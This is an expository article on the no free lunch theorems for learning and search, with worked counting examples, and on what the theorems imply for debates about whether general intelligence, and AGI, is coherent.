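# No free lunch theorems and whether general intelligence exists

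## The claim that no intelligence can be general

The no free lunch theorems are mathematical results about methods that learn from examples and methods that search for good solutions. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert and others published the best-known versions between 1992 and 1997. The theorems show that if every possible problem of a given kind counts equally, all methods, including random guessing, do equally well on average.

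Some researchers think the no free lunch theorems apply to minds as well. If every gain on some tasks comes with an equal loss on others, no person or machine can be good at everything, and "general intelligence" may not refer to anything. Much of the AI industry is organised around building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. That goal is incoherent if the argument works, and even if it fails, the theorems may still limit what such a system could be like.

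Prominent researchers disagree about this claim. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-written by Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, denies that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way and cites the theorems against several definitions of AGI. When LeCun stated his view earlier, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains are "extremely general", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, object that the theorems would make general learning "essentially futile", which contradicts experience.

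### Learners, targets and biases

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of someone who eats oatmeal every morning and wants to predict, before the first spoonful, whether it will be tasty. The eater can check whether the bowl is hot or cold, whether it looks bright or dull, and whether it reeks, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose these features fully determine the taste. Then some true rule, called the *target function*, assigns "tasty" or "not tasty" to each of the eight kinds. With two possible verdicts for each kind, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions.

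A *learner* is anything that uses past bowls to make predictions about new ones, such as a person, a statistical routine or a neural network. Mathematically, it is a mapping from data to a guessed rule. If a learner has tried six of the eight kinds and all six were bad, four target functions still fit, because each of the two untried kinds may be either bad or tasty.

A *loss* is a score for mistakes. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average over the two untried kinds is the *off-training-set error*, which here can only be 0, ½ or 1. The average leaves out the other six kinds because a learner could get them right from memory alone, which would not show whether it can generalise.

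Most people would predict that the last two kinds are bad as well, but the data are consistent with all four remaining rules. Whatever leads a learner to favour one of these rules is its *inductive bias*. In the standard definition, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave in 1980 and Gordon and desJardins quote in a later survey, a bias is any basis for choosing between generalisations other than "strict consistency with the instances". The word does not imply prejudice or error here. Preferences for smooth curves and for short formulas are both inductive biases.

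Whether a bias helps depends on which target functions occur. If the eater buys all the oats from one bad mill, bowls of different kinds will tend to taste alike, and "the rest are bad too" is a good guess. If a cook saves the good oats for the combinations that the eater tries last, that guess is a bad one. A *task distribution* states which target functions can occur and how probable each is. The *uniform distribution* gives each of the 256 functions a probability of 1/256. Under that distribution, six bad bowls give the eater no information about the seventh.

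### From Hume to the theorems

David Hume set out the worry behind all this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739 and again, more briefly, in 1748. People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread has done so in the past. This inference seems to need a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's case against that principle as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot establish the principle, because there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks like all the others but poisons the eater. Experience cannot establish it either, since arguing that the principle will hold because it has held before assumes the principle.

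Hume attributed such inferences to custom, a natural instinct that he thought might serve people better than slow and fallible reasoning. He did not advise anyone to stop making these inferences. In terms of the oatmeal example, custom is an inductive bias that people have without having argued for it.

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that Hume's principle was also too vague. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Until that date, every green emerald observed is also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well. But they disagree about every emerald first observed afterwards. Both hypotheses project a past regularity, so a learner can't choose between them just by expecting the future to be like the past, and needs a bias about which regularities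 to project.

It is tempting to answer that green is simply the simpler hypothesis. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, have an arithmetical example that shows how much work this answer leaves undone. Take an unknown rule on the whole numbers from 0 to 18. It sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Where does it send 0? The natural guess is *f*(*x*) = *x*, hence 0. But the rule

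*g*(*x*) = *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 (keeping only the remainder after division by 19)

fits the same three observations and sends 0 to 9. A statistician might defend the first rule by pointing out that it belongs to a small family. There are only 361 straight-line rules of this kind, against 130,321 rules when cubic terms are allowed, so a straight line that fits three points is less likely to have done so by luck. The trouble is that *g* also belongs to a family of exactly 361, namely the rules that begin *x*³ − 4*x*² and leave the last two coefficients open. That family looks rigged, and the straight lines do not. Yet the counting argument treats the two alike, so the sense that one of them is rigged must come from somewhere else. It is a bias.

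Mitchell introduced this point to computer science in 1980. A program with no bias keeps every rule consistent with its data and treats those rules equally. After the six bad bowls, it has four rules left. Two of them classify the seventh bowl as tasty and two classify it as bad, so the program can't decide between them. It can recall the bowls it has already seen but can't predict any others.

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that better-than-chance performance in some learning situations is offset by an equal degree of worse-than-chance performance in others. Within a year, Rao and colleagues (1995) raised the main objection in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* They accepted the proof but argued that it sums performance over all targets without considering how probable each one is, so the result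 is relevant only in "a uniformly random universe". Much of the later argument about general intelligence depends on this objection.

Wolpert had published early versions in 1992, and his fullest treatment of learning is *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996). He credits the name "no free lunch" to another computer scientist, David Haussler. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) extended the result to search. A learner tries to estimate a whole rule from a fixed set of examples, while a search method picks its own examples one after another and tries to find where the target function is highest or lowest, as an engineer might test one wing shape after another for the least drag. The paper on search became the more famous of the two, with over 10,000 citations by the summer of 2020.

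The theorems parallel Hume's dilemma fairly closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as a version of its first half, because for any learning method there are possible situations in which it does badly, so pure reasoning cannot guarantee that it will do well. The second half has a modern counterpart too. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a learner that starts without a bias and tries to acquire a good one, from experience or through evolution, faces another learning problem, to which the same counting applies. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule for answering numerical questions and killed if it answers wrongly. If the initial rules are a uniform sample of all possible rules, the creatures that survive the first three days do no better than chance on a new question on the fourth, because selection has removed those that failed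 the old questions without favouring any particular answer to the new one. Real evolution can do better only because its starting point was not uniform.

In *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the 1997 paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian argue that a researcher who shows that a new search method wins on a set of benchmark problems has thereby proved that it does worse than average on all the others. That is correct only if the others all count equally, including the vast majority that nobody will ever need to solve. Wolpert does not claim that they do. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert treats the uniform distribution as a device for proving things, and the theorems are "in no sense" a recommendation to use it as a picture of the world. A method's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it is actually used on. But Wolpert warns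 that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to choose a method for them, because that requires knowing something about how they are distributed.

### Three meanings of "general"

Each side accuses the other of muddling terms, with some reason. The word "general" has at least three meanings in this debate, and an argument that is sound under one meaning can fail under another.

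"General" can mean *good at every possible task*. This is the meaning that the theorems apply to directly, and only a proof could settle whether anything is general in this sense, because there are too many possible tasks to test. Three yes-or-no features allow 256 target functions, and thirty allow two to the power of about a billion. If "good" means better than chance on average, with every target function counted equally, then nothing can be general in this sense. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define a similar idea, universal intelligence, as good performance across all computable environments, but with the important difference that their measure gives simple environments more weight.

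"General" can also mean *good at a wide range of the tasks found in the world*, or quick to learn them. A system could do well at every task that anyone ever meets and still be consistent with the theorems, if it did badly only on target functions that never occur. The theorems rule out this kind of generality only if we also assume that the world's tasks are so varied, or conflict so much, that no single bias suits many of them. Arguments about the structure of the world bear on that assumption, as do experiments that reveal which biases people, animals and neural networks bring to a new problem, and the record of broad systems competing with specialised ones on real work.

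Finally, "general" can mean *as good as people*, which is roughly how most definitions of AGI use it. The test is to give people and machines the same tasks and compare their performance. The theorems have almost no bearing on the result, since people exist and whatever they can do is evidently possible. Whether the human range of abilities should be called general is still open to argument. Goldfeder and colleagues say that it should not. They distinguish the broad stock of skills that an ordinary educated adult has from the human capacity to specialise in "any" field, such as plumbing or advanced mathematics. They hold that calling either one general is circular, because it takes human abilities as the standard of generality and then finds that humans meet it. That standard leaves out abilities that people lack, such as echolocating at a high level, as bats do.

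That is a fair objection to defining generality by human ability, but it is much weaker as evidence that people lack a wide range. Someone who cannot echolocate like a bat may still be able to learn thousands of other things, and a list of human failures, however long, does not measure how much people can do. A machine might also have a wide range without matching the human one, if it surpassed people across most of science but could not make a bed.

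Psychologists use the phrase in a fourth sense, which is best kept out of the dispute. They call a statistical factor behind IQ scores "general intelligence", or *g*. It reflects the tendency of people who do well on one subtest to do well on the others. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless as a goal for AI but expressly exempts *g* from this criticism. These positions are consistent because *g* describes how people differ from each other on a set of tests, and it would exist even if every human mind were confined to the same narrow range of tasks.

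## Proof that all methods tie on average

Ebtekar and colleagues use only counting to prove that all learners tie on average on any finite problem. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible labels, and a learner has seen the correct labels of *m* inputs, with *m* smaller than *n*. A target function can be written as a table with *n* rows, one for each input, and a label in each row. The data fill in *m* of the rows. Each of the other *n* − *m* rows may hold any of the *k* labels, so *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ target functions fit the data.

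If we choose a label for an input that the learner has not seen, we fill in one more row, and *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the fitting functions have that label in that row. This number is the same for every label, so each of the *k* labels is correct in exactly 1/*k* of the fitting functions.

The learner sees the same training data under every fitting function, so it guesses the same label for an unseen input under all of them. That guess is right for 1/*k* of the functions, whether the learner chose it by careful analysis or at random. The error on each unseen input, averaged over the fitting functions, is therefore 1 − 1/*k*. The off-training-set error is an average over unseen inputs, so its average over the fitting functions is also 1 − 1/*k*, or one half when there are two labels.

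More data do not help under this average, because the answer does not depend on *m*. The same counting gives exact odds for the arithmetical puzzle from the previous section, in which a rule sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. With 19 inputs, 19 labels and three observations, 19¹⁶ rules fit, or about 288 quintillion. About 15 quintillion of these rules give each possible answer at 0, so the natural guess is right under one rule in 19.

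### The count for eight kinds of oatmeal

Return to the oatmeal eater, with eight kinds of bowl and two verdicts. This time the eater has tried five kinds, which leaves 2³ = 8 ways to complete the table. The eater might guess that the other three kinds are all bad, that they are all tasty, or that they are bad, tasty and bad, in that order. The off-training-set error of each guess depends on the truth as follows:

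| True verdicts on the three untried kinds | Error of "all bad" | Error of "all tasty" | Error of "bad, tasty, bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad, bad, bad | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| bad, bad, tasty | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| bad, tasty, bad | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| bad, tasty, tasty | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| tasty, bad, bad | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| tasty, bad, tasty | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty, bad | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| tasty, tasty, tasty | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
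| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each column contains the same eight numbers in a different order, and so would the columns for the five guesses that the table leaves out. Every learner that gives definite answers therefore gets one completion entirely right and one entirely wrong. This means that such learners can't be divided here in the way people often picture, into generalists that are fairly good at everything and specialists that are excellent at a few things and poor at the rest.

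A learner can make its scores vary less only by hedging. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider learners that give a probability for each answer instead of choosing one, and they measure error as the probability given to the wrong answer. The closer a learner's probabilities stay to 50%, the fewer very good and very bad scores it gets, but its average error is still one half.

The table looks the same whatever the first five bowls tasted like. Those bowls could have turned out in 2⁵ = 32 ways, each leaving 8 possible target functions, so the average over all 32 × 8 = 256 target functions is also one half.

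Revising the guess after every bowl doesn't help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show this with an eater who predicts the taste on each of three mornings, knowing only how the earlier mornings went. There are eight possible histories. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to predict, because the eater needs a prediction for each of seven possible records: the empty one, two after one morning and four after two. Each of the 128 predictors makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. This is because, for any predictor, each of the eight patterns of hits and misses occurs in exactly one history. We can find that history by going through the mornings in order, making the bowl taste as predicted for a hit and the opposite for a miss.

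### Wolpert's theorem and its assumptions

Wolpert's 1996 theorem is the general form of this result. Write *C* for the off-training-set error, *d* for the data and E for an average in which every target function has equal weight. Then for any two learners A and B,

E(*C* | *d*, A) = E(*C* | *d*, B).

The equation also holds if we fix only the number of examples and average over the possible examples. The simple version of the theorem makes four assumptions, and the proof uses all of them.

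First, the proof assumes there is no noise, so bowls of one kind always taste the same. Once the data fill in a row of the table, that row stays fixed. With noise, all methods can still tie, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, if the average also runs uniformly over the possible kinds of noise. Each target that makes a certain kind of bowl tasty 70% of the time then has a counterpart that makes it tasty 30% of the time, and the two cancel out.

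The loss is also zero-one, so every wrong label counts equally. Suppose instead that the labels are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the loss is the squared distance from the truth. Always guessing 1 then gives an average loss of 2/3, while always guessing 0 gives 5/3, so these two methods no longer tie. *The Existence of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996), published the same year, examines the differences between learners that do remain.

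Only unseen inputs count towards the score. If the score covered all eight kinds of bowl after five tastings, an eater who remembered the five results would have an average error of 3/16, and one who predicted the opposite of all five would have 13/16. Most of learning theory scores learners on all inputs, but Wolpert thought that using only unseen ones was the more natural measure of generalisation.

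The fourth assumption is that the average over target functions is uniform. This applies only to the labels. The inputs can occur with any frequency, so some kinds of bowl can be much more common than others and all methods still tie on average.

Learners still tie on average if they test several methods before choosing one. Researchers often choose this way, using *cross-validation*. They set aside part of the data, train each method on the rest, and keep the method that makes the fewest errors on the part they set aside. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same list of favourite methods. One uses cross-validation, and the other uses "anti-cross-validation", keeping the method that did worst. Each scientist's whole procedure turns data into a guessed rule, so it counts as a learner, and the two tie. The examples set aside for testing are still rows that the data have filled in, and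 the surviving rules are as evenly split on the other rows as before.

Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct target functions on which the second scientist wins, or to imagine anyone wanting to work that way. He concludes that the universal preference for cross-validation must rest on some assumption about which targets occur. Researchers often argue over other assumptions of this kind, such as a preference for smooth functions, but nobody disputes this one, even though it has never been written down.

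### The same count for search

Since a search method chooses its own data, one might expect a clever one to pull ahead. Wolpert and Macready proved that it does not. Let *d* be a sequence of *m* values, in the order in which a method finds them. Their theorem is that the sum

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*), taken over all functions *f*,

is the same for every search method *a*. For a method that involves no chance, each probability in the sum is 1 or 0, depending on whether the method finds exactly that sequence when it runs on *f*. The sum therefore counts the functions that produce the sequence.

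The count works much as it did for learning. The method picks its first point before it has seen any of the function's values. To produce a given sequence, the function must have the sequence's first value at that point, which fills in one row of its table. The method uses that value to pick a second point, whose row is still empty, and the sequence's second value fills it in. After *m* steps, *m* rows are full and the rest are free, so with *n* points and *k* possible values, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions produce the sequence. Different methods may fill in different rows, but they all fill in *m* of them, so the count is the same for every method. Wolpert and Macready prove this formally by induction on *m* and extend the proof to methods that make random choices.

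Only eight functions assign 0 or 1 to each of three points, so we can check them all. Suppose the aim is to find a point with value 1. A fixed method visits points 1, 2 and 3 in that order. An adaptive method starts at point 2. If it finds a 0 there, it goes to point 3 and then point 1. If it finds a 1, it goes to point 1 and then point 3.

| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Sequence in fixed order | Sequence in adaptive order | Evaluations to first 1, fixed | Evaluations to first 1, adaptive |
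|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods produce each of the eight sequences exactly once, so any score that depends only on the sequence has the same total for both. For example, each method needs a total of 11 evaluations to find a 1 in each of the seven functions that contain one. After two evaluations per function, each method has found a 1 in six of the eight functions, though not the same six.

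Hill climbing is a popular method for finding high values. It checks the neighbouring points and moves to the highest. On average over all possible functions, it finds high values no faster than a method that always moves to the lowest neighbour. This is because the values at neighbouring points are unrelated on most functions, so moving to a higher point doesn't make the next points any more likely to be high.

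Wolpert and Macready use the theorem to calculate what chance alone would achieve. If every function is equally likely, the probability that a method has found one of the top 1% of possible values after 100 evaluations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This probability is the same for all methods, so we can calculate it using the easiest one. They suggest using figures like this as benchmarks. If a method's best value improves no faster than the benchmark, the researcher has little reason to call the method well suited to the problem.

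Wolpert and Macready's theorem counts only distinct evaluations. Many practical search methods keep no record of the points they have tried and evaluate some of them repeatedly, but those repeats are not counted. Computing time is also ignored, so a method that takes a second to choose its next point can tie with one that takes a week. The theorem doesn't cover techniques such as branch and bound, which use the structure of a partial solution to determine that it cannot lead to a good one.

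### The worst-case theorem in textbooks

Many textbooks on learning theory use the name "no free lunch theorem" for a different result. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a version for problems with two labels and a learner that sees *m* examples, where *m* is less than half the number of possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a distribution of examples on which some other rule makes no errors, but the learner has an error rate of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The error rate covers all inputs, including those in the sample.

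In the proof, an adversary knows how the learner works. The adversary picks 2*m* inputs, makes them equally likely, and considers every way of labelling them. A sample of *m* examples covers at most half of these inputs. On the others, the counting proof applies, and the learner is wrong half the time on average. Its error over all 2*m* inputs, averaged over the labellings, is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼. At least one labelling must give an expected error of ¼ or more, and the adversary chooses that labelling as the truth. Another learner that always guesses this labelling makes no mistakes.

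The fractions 1/8 and 1/7 come from the last step. Let *p* be the probability that the learner's error is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in that case and below 1/8 otherwise, so the expected error is at most *p* + (1 − *p*)/8. For the expected error to be at least 1/4, *p* must be at least 1/7. Other cut-offs give other fractions, and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses 1/10 for both the error cut-off and the probability.

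The proof itself is not in doubt. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote it out in a form that a computer can check line by line. Hirata gets the crucial one half by pairing target functions that agree everywhere except on a single unseen input. The learner receives the same data from both functions in a pair, so it gives the same answer for both and is wrong about exactly one.

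The condition on the amount of data is easy to meet. Thirty yes-or-no features give about 1.07 billion possible inputs, so a learner with 500 million examples can still lose to the adversary. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, proved a version for inputs with unequal frequencies. The amount of data a learner needs then depends on how evenly the examples are spread over the possible inputs.

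The adversary's power comes from being free to label the inputs in any way. Suppose the eater knows that porridge is tasty below some temperature and bad above it, but not what the temperature is. Infinitely many rules are still possible, yet a bound in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book implies that 22 examples are enough to keep the error at or below 1/8 with probability at least 6/7, however the examples are distributed. The adversary can no longer make a bowl bad if a hotter one is tasty, so each example gives the eater information about bowls that are not in the sample.

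### Why a tie is more than a possible defeat

The claim that all learners tie on average is stronger than the claim that every learner can be defeated, and the proof of the second uses the first as a step. If a learner's average error is one half, its error must be at least one half on some target, so the tie implies that every learner does badly on some target. The reverse does not hold. If one learner fails on one of ten tasks and another fails on nine, both can be defeated, but the first does much better on average.

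Learning theory contains real cases of this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot about predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Belot showed that, by several standards of good performance, every computable predictor has a rival that does well on all the same sequences and on others too. So some predictors are strictly better than others, but none is best.

The two claims also rest on different assumptions. The tie is an average, so it depends on how much weight each target function gets. The claim that every method can be beaten requires only that a bad target exists, however improbable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer this weaker claim for that reason. They say that there is no universal learner, meaning that for any method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such method does well.

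In arguments about general intelligence, the claim that every gain on some tasks comes with an equal loss on others depends on the tie and the equal weights it assumes. The worst-case theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that every mind would fail at something, which is compatible with one mind being far more general than another.

### Common misstatements

The tie theorems are about total performance over a complete list of functions. They do not rank or equate methods on any particular function. Most of the popular versions are wrong because they omit the requirement that the list be complete.

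One method can beat another on a real set of problems, although the theorem can be misstated as ruling this out. In the oatmeal table, for example, take the four completions in which at most one of the untried kinds is tasty. On those four, "all bad" has an average error of 1/4 and "all tasty" has an average error of 3/4. The advantage reverses on the other four, as the theorem requires, but this doesn't affect an eater who never encounters them. Wolpert and Macready do warn against assuming that a method that wins on a few sample problems will also win on different ones.

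Across all functions, two methods' wins over each other must add up to the same total size, but one method can win more often. In the search table, the adaptive method finds a 1 sooner on three functions and the fixed method finds one sooner on only two. The totals still agree because one of the fixed method's wins is by two evaluations and all the other wins are by one. People also say that if method A beats method B on some functions, B must beat A on just as many. Wolpert and Macready put it this way in a 1995 abstract, reproduced on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, which says that B wins on "exactly as many other functions". They qualified this with "loosely speaking", which is necessary because the number of wins can differ.

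Although the two methods in the same table tie on average, the fixed method beats the adaptive one by two evaluations when the values are 1, 0, 0, and the adaptive method never beats the fixed one by two. Wolpert and Macready call this a "head-to-head" distinction and prove that such distinctions exist between some pairs of search methods. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid losing by a wide margin could therefore have a reason to prefer one method, even with every function weighted equally. Wolpert later speculated that such a distinction might eventually justify choosing cross-validation over its opposite, but as of 2020 nobody had shown that it does.

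Some readers take the theorems to prove that learning is impossible. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) traces that conclusion to the assumption that all possible distributions are equally likely, which Rao and colleagues objected to.

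## Conditions under which the tie holds

### Closed sets of functions

Search methods can tie even on a small subset of all possible functions. Suppose one of four boxes contains a prize, each box is equally likely to hold it, and a searcher opens boxes until the prize turns up. Only four of the 16 functions that mark each box as full or empty are possible, yet every order of opening takes 2½ boxes on average. If the prize is instead always in box 1 or box 2, with equal probability, numerical order takes 1½ boxes on average and reverse order takes 3½.

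In the first case, rearranging the contents of the boxes always gives one of the four functions. In the second case, swapping the contents of boxes 2 and 3 can give a function outside the set, because the prize is never in one of those boxes. Such a rearrangement is called a *permutation*, and a set of functions is *closed under permutation* if rearranging any member always gives a member of the set. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that when the functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally on it if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

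*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) gives an example of how easily a set can fail this test. The four functions with one prize form a closed set, which stays closed when we add the function with no prize. If we then add a function with prizes in boxes 1 and 2, the set is no longer closed, because it lacks the function with prizes in boxes 1 and 3.

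Functions can be sorted into classes that share the same stock of values, such as one prize and three blanks, and a closed set always contains whole classes. A search that runs to the end finds the whole stock in some order, and by the counting argument of the previous section, no two functions give the same method the same order. Every method therefore produces each possible order exactly once per class, so all methods tie on a closed set. If a set is not closed, some function *f* in it has a rearranged version *g* outside it. One method can open the boxes in numerical order, and another can open them in an order that produces the same sequence of values on *g* as the first method finds on *f*. If only that exact sequence scores, the first method scores on *f*, but the second could score only on *g*, which is not in the set, so the two methods do not tie.

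Igel and Toussaint also removed the requirement that all functions be equally likely. Search methods tie if and only if any two functions that take the same values the same number of times have the same probability. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, call such a distribution "block" uniform. The number of prizes can follow any distribution, as long as a box's position gives no information about its contents.

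Under this weaker condition, search methods still tie, but learners can differ. Suppose the oatmeal eater thinks that any number of tasty kinds from 0 to 8 is equally likely, and that all arrangements of a given number are equally likely. No order of tasting finds a tasty bowl faster than another. But after six bad bowls, the seventh is bad with probability 7/8, so a learner that predicts "bad" does much better than one that predicts "tasty". The bad bowls are evidence about how many kinds are tasty, though not about which ones.

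Igel and Toussaint (2001) proved in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that closed sets are very rare. For example, functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of eight points fall into nine classes, according to whether they have 0, 1, 2 or up to 8 ones. A non-empty closed set is a union of one or more of these classes, so there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 of them, out of 2²⁵⁶ − 1, or about 10⁷⁷, non-empty sets of functions.

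This count treats all sets of functions as equally likely, so it does not establish that real problems almost certainly break the tie. Anyone who objects to weighting all functions equally should object to this assumption too. Igel and Toussaint recognised the gap and offered a better argument, based on structure. In most practical problems, some points are neighbours and others are not, and neighbouring points have related values. For example, two wing shapes that differ by a millimetre have similar drag. If the best point is never next to the worst one, the set of possible functions is not closed, because some rearrangement would put those two points side by side. A limit on how many separate valleys a function may have also breaks closure, unless the limit is so loose that it excludes nothing.

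Even when the tie breaks, the difference between methods may be small. If we drop one function from the 256, the set is no longer closed, but the average scores of any two methods still differ by at most 1/255 when scores range from 0 to 1. The closure theorem also doesn't show which method is better.

### Success as fit

Wolpert puts less weight on the list of functions than on their probabilities. A method's expected score is a sum with one term for each function:

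expected score of method *a* = Σ (score of *a* on *f*) × P(*f*).

This is an *inner product* of two lists, a profile of the method and the task distribution. Neither list contains any information about what the other describes.

One search method from the previous section visits points 1, 2 and 3 in order. The other starts at point 2 and goes to point 3 next if it finds a 0. Suppose exactly one point has the value 1, and its likely location differs between two worlds.

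| Position of the 1 | Evaluations, fixed order | Evaluations, adaptive order | Probability in world A | Probability in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Point 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Point 3 | 3 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In world A, the fixed method needs 2 evaluations on average and the adaptive one needs 1¾. In world B, the fixed method needs 1¾ and the adaptive one 2¼. If all three positions are equally likely, both need 2. Neither method is inherently better, since each does well only when the cases it solves quickly are common.

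The fit need not be deliberate or explicit. Wolpert and Macready give the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Decades of research have produced methods that fit the instances researchers care about, although the distribution of those instances is hard to write down. But someone who knows that a problem has a certain structure and uses a method that ignores it has no guarantee of beating random search.

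A *prior* is a distribution that someone adopts before seeing any data. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, a reply to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, Wolpert (2021) argues that there are, loosely speaking, "as many priors" under which method A beats method B as the reverse. In the simplest case, there are two functions, and A beats B on the first by as much as B beats A on the second. A prior is then a single number, the probability *p* of the first function. A wins when *p* is above ½, B wins when it is below, and they tie only at ½.

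Igel and Toussaint proved that a prior chosen at random satisfies the condition for a tie with probability zero. Wolpert can agree with this because almost every prior favours one method or the other, but the priors on each side balance. As he warned, knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is therefore not enough to show which method is better.

The balance among priors is not independent evidence that real problems are balanced. A method's expected score is a weighted sum of the probabilities P(*f*), so averaging over all priors replaces each P(*f*) with its average. That average is the same for every function, which gives the uniform distribution again. Anyone with a reason to expect some functions more than others has the same reason to favour the priors that make those functions likely.

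In Wolpert's most surprising example, the two scientists from the previous section have only two methods to choose from. The first scientist keeps the method that did best on held-out data, and the second keeps the one that did worst. "Majority" predicts that every untried bowl will taste like most of the bowls so far, and "anti-majority" predicts the opposite. If all kinds of bowl taste the same, the first scientist chooses majority and is always right, while the second chooses anti-majority and is always wrong.

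But suppose the cook saves the good oats for the kinds that the eater tries last. After six bad bowls, majority has a perfect record, so the first scientist predicts that the last two kinds are bad and is wrong about both, while the second scientist is right. The two scientists always make opposite predictions, provided they break ties in opposite ways, so their error rates add up to 1. Anti-cross-validation therefore beats a coin toss only under priors where cross-validation does worse than one.

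Searchers with equal averages can also have a far more lopsided head-to-head record than the three wins to two in the previous section's search table. Suppose a prize is in one of 100 boxes. One searcher opens boxes 1 to 100 in order, while another opens boxes 2 to 100 in order and then box 1. The second searcher wins by one step in 99 of the 100 possible cases and loses by 99 steps in the other, so both need 50½ steps on average.

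This is no reason to search in the second way if the goal is to maximise one's own average score, which is the usual standard in decision theory. Wolpert suggests that such differences might have mattered in natural selection, where organisms compete with each other. These differences also weaken the argument against general intelligence, because one mind could beat another on 99% of tasks even if its total gain on those tasks equalled its total loss on the rest.

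### Exceptions under equal weights

The tie does not hold for some kinds of problem, even when every function counts equally. Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* gives an example from *self-play*, where a program trains by playing both sides of a game and then selects a champion. The champion's score is its payoff against an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply. That reply may never have come up in training, so the score depends on more than the values the search has found, whereas the original proof assumes it depends only on those values.

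Their example has two moves, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of ½ or 1, which allows 16 payoff tables. Suppose that in training, the player sees one reply to each move and gets ½ with move 1 and 1 with move 2. Four tables remain possible. Move 1 guarantees only ½ in all four, because the opponent can repeat the reply that gave ½. Move 2 guarantees 1 in two of the tables and ½ in the other two, for an average of ¾. Choosing move 2 therefore gives a guaranteed payoff that is higher on average and never lower.

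The advantage arises because once a reply gives a move a low payoff, that move can never guarantee more than that payoff. Untried replies remain as unpredictable as before, but the player has learned a limit on the worst outcome. The gain also depends on how the player trains. With many possible replies and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, trying every reply to a single move eventually gives about 37% more than an untrained player can expect. Spending the same number of trials on one reply to each of many moves gives almost no gain.

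In biological coevolution, species evolve in response to each other, but nobody picks a champion for a final match. Wolpert and Macready conclude that the tie still holds there if the population never returns to an earlier state. *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution* leaves open the general question of which kinds of coevolution break the tie.

Problems that change during the search can also be exceptions. In an example from Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper, the whole function shifts by one point at every step. A method that moves along with it sees the same value every time, and other methods do not. The tie holds again if we average over all the ways a function could change, but not if we know that it shifts.

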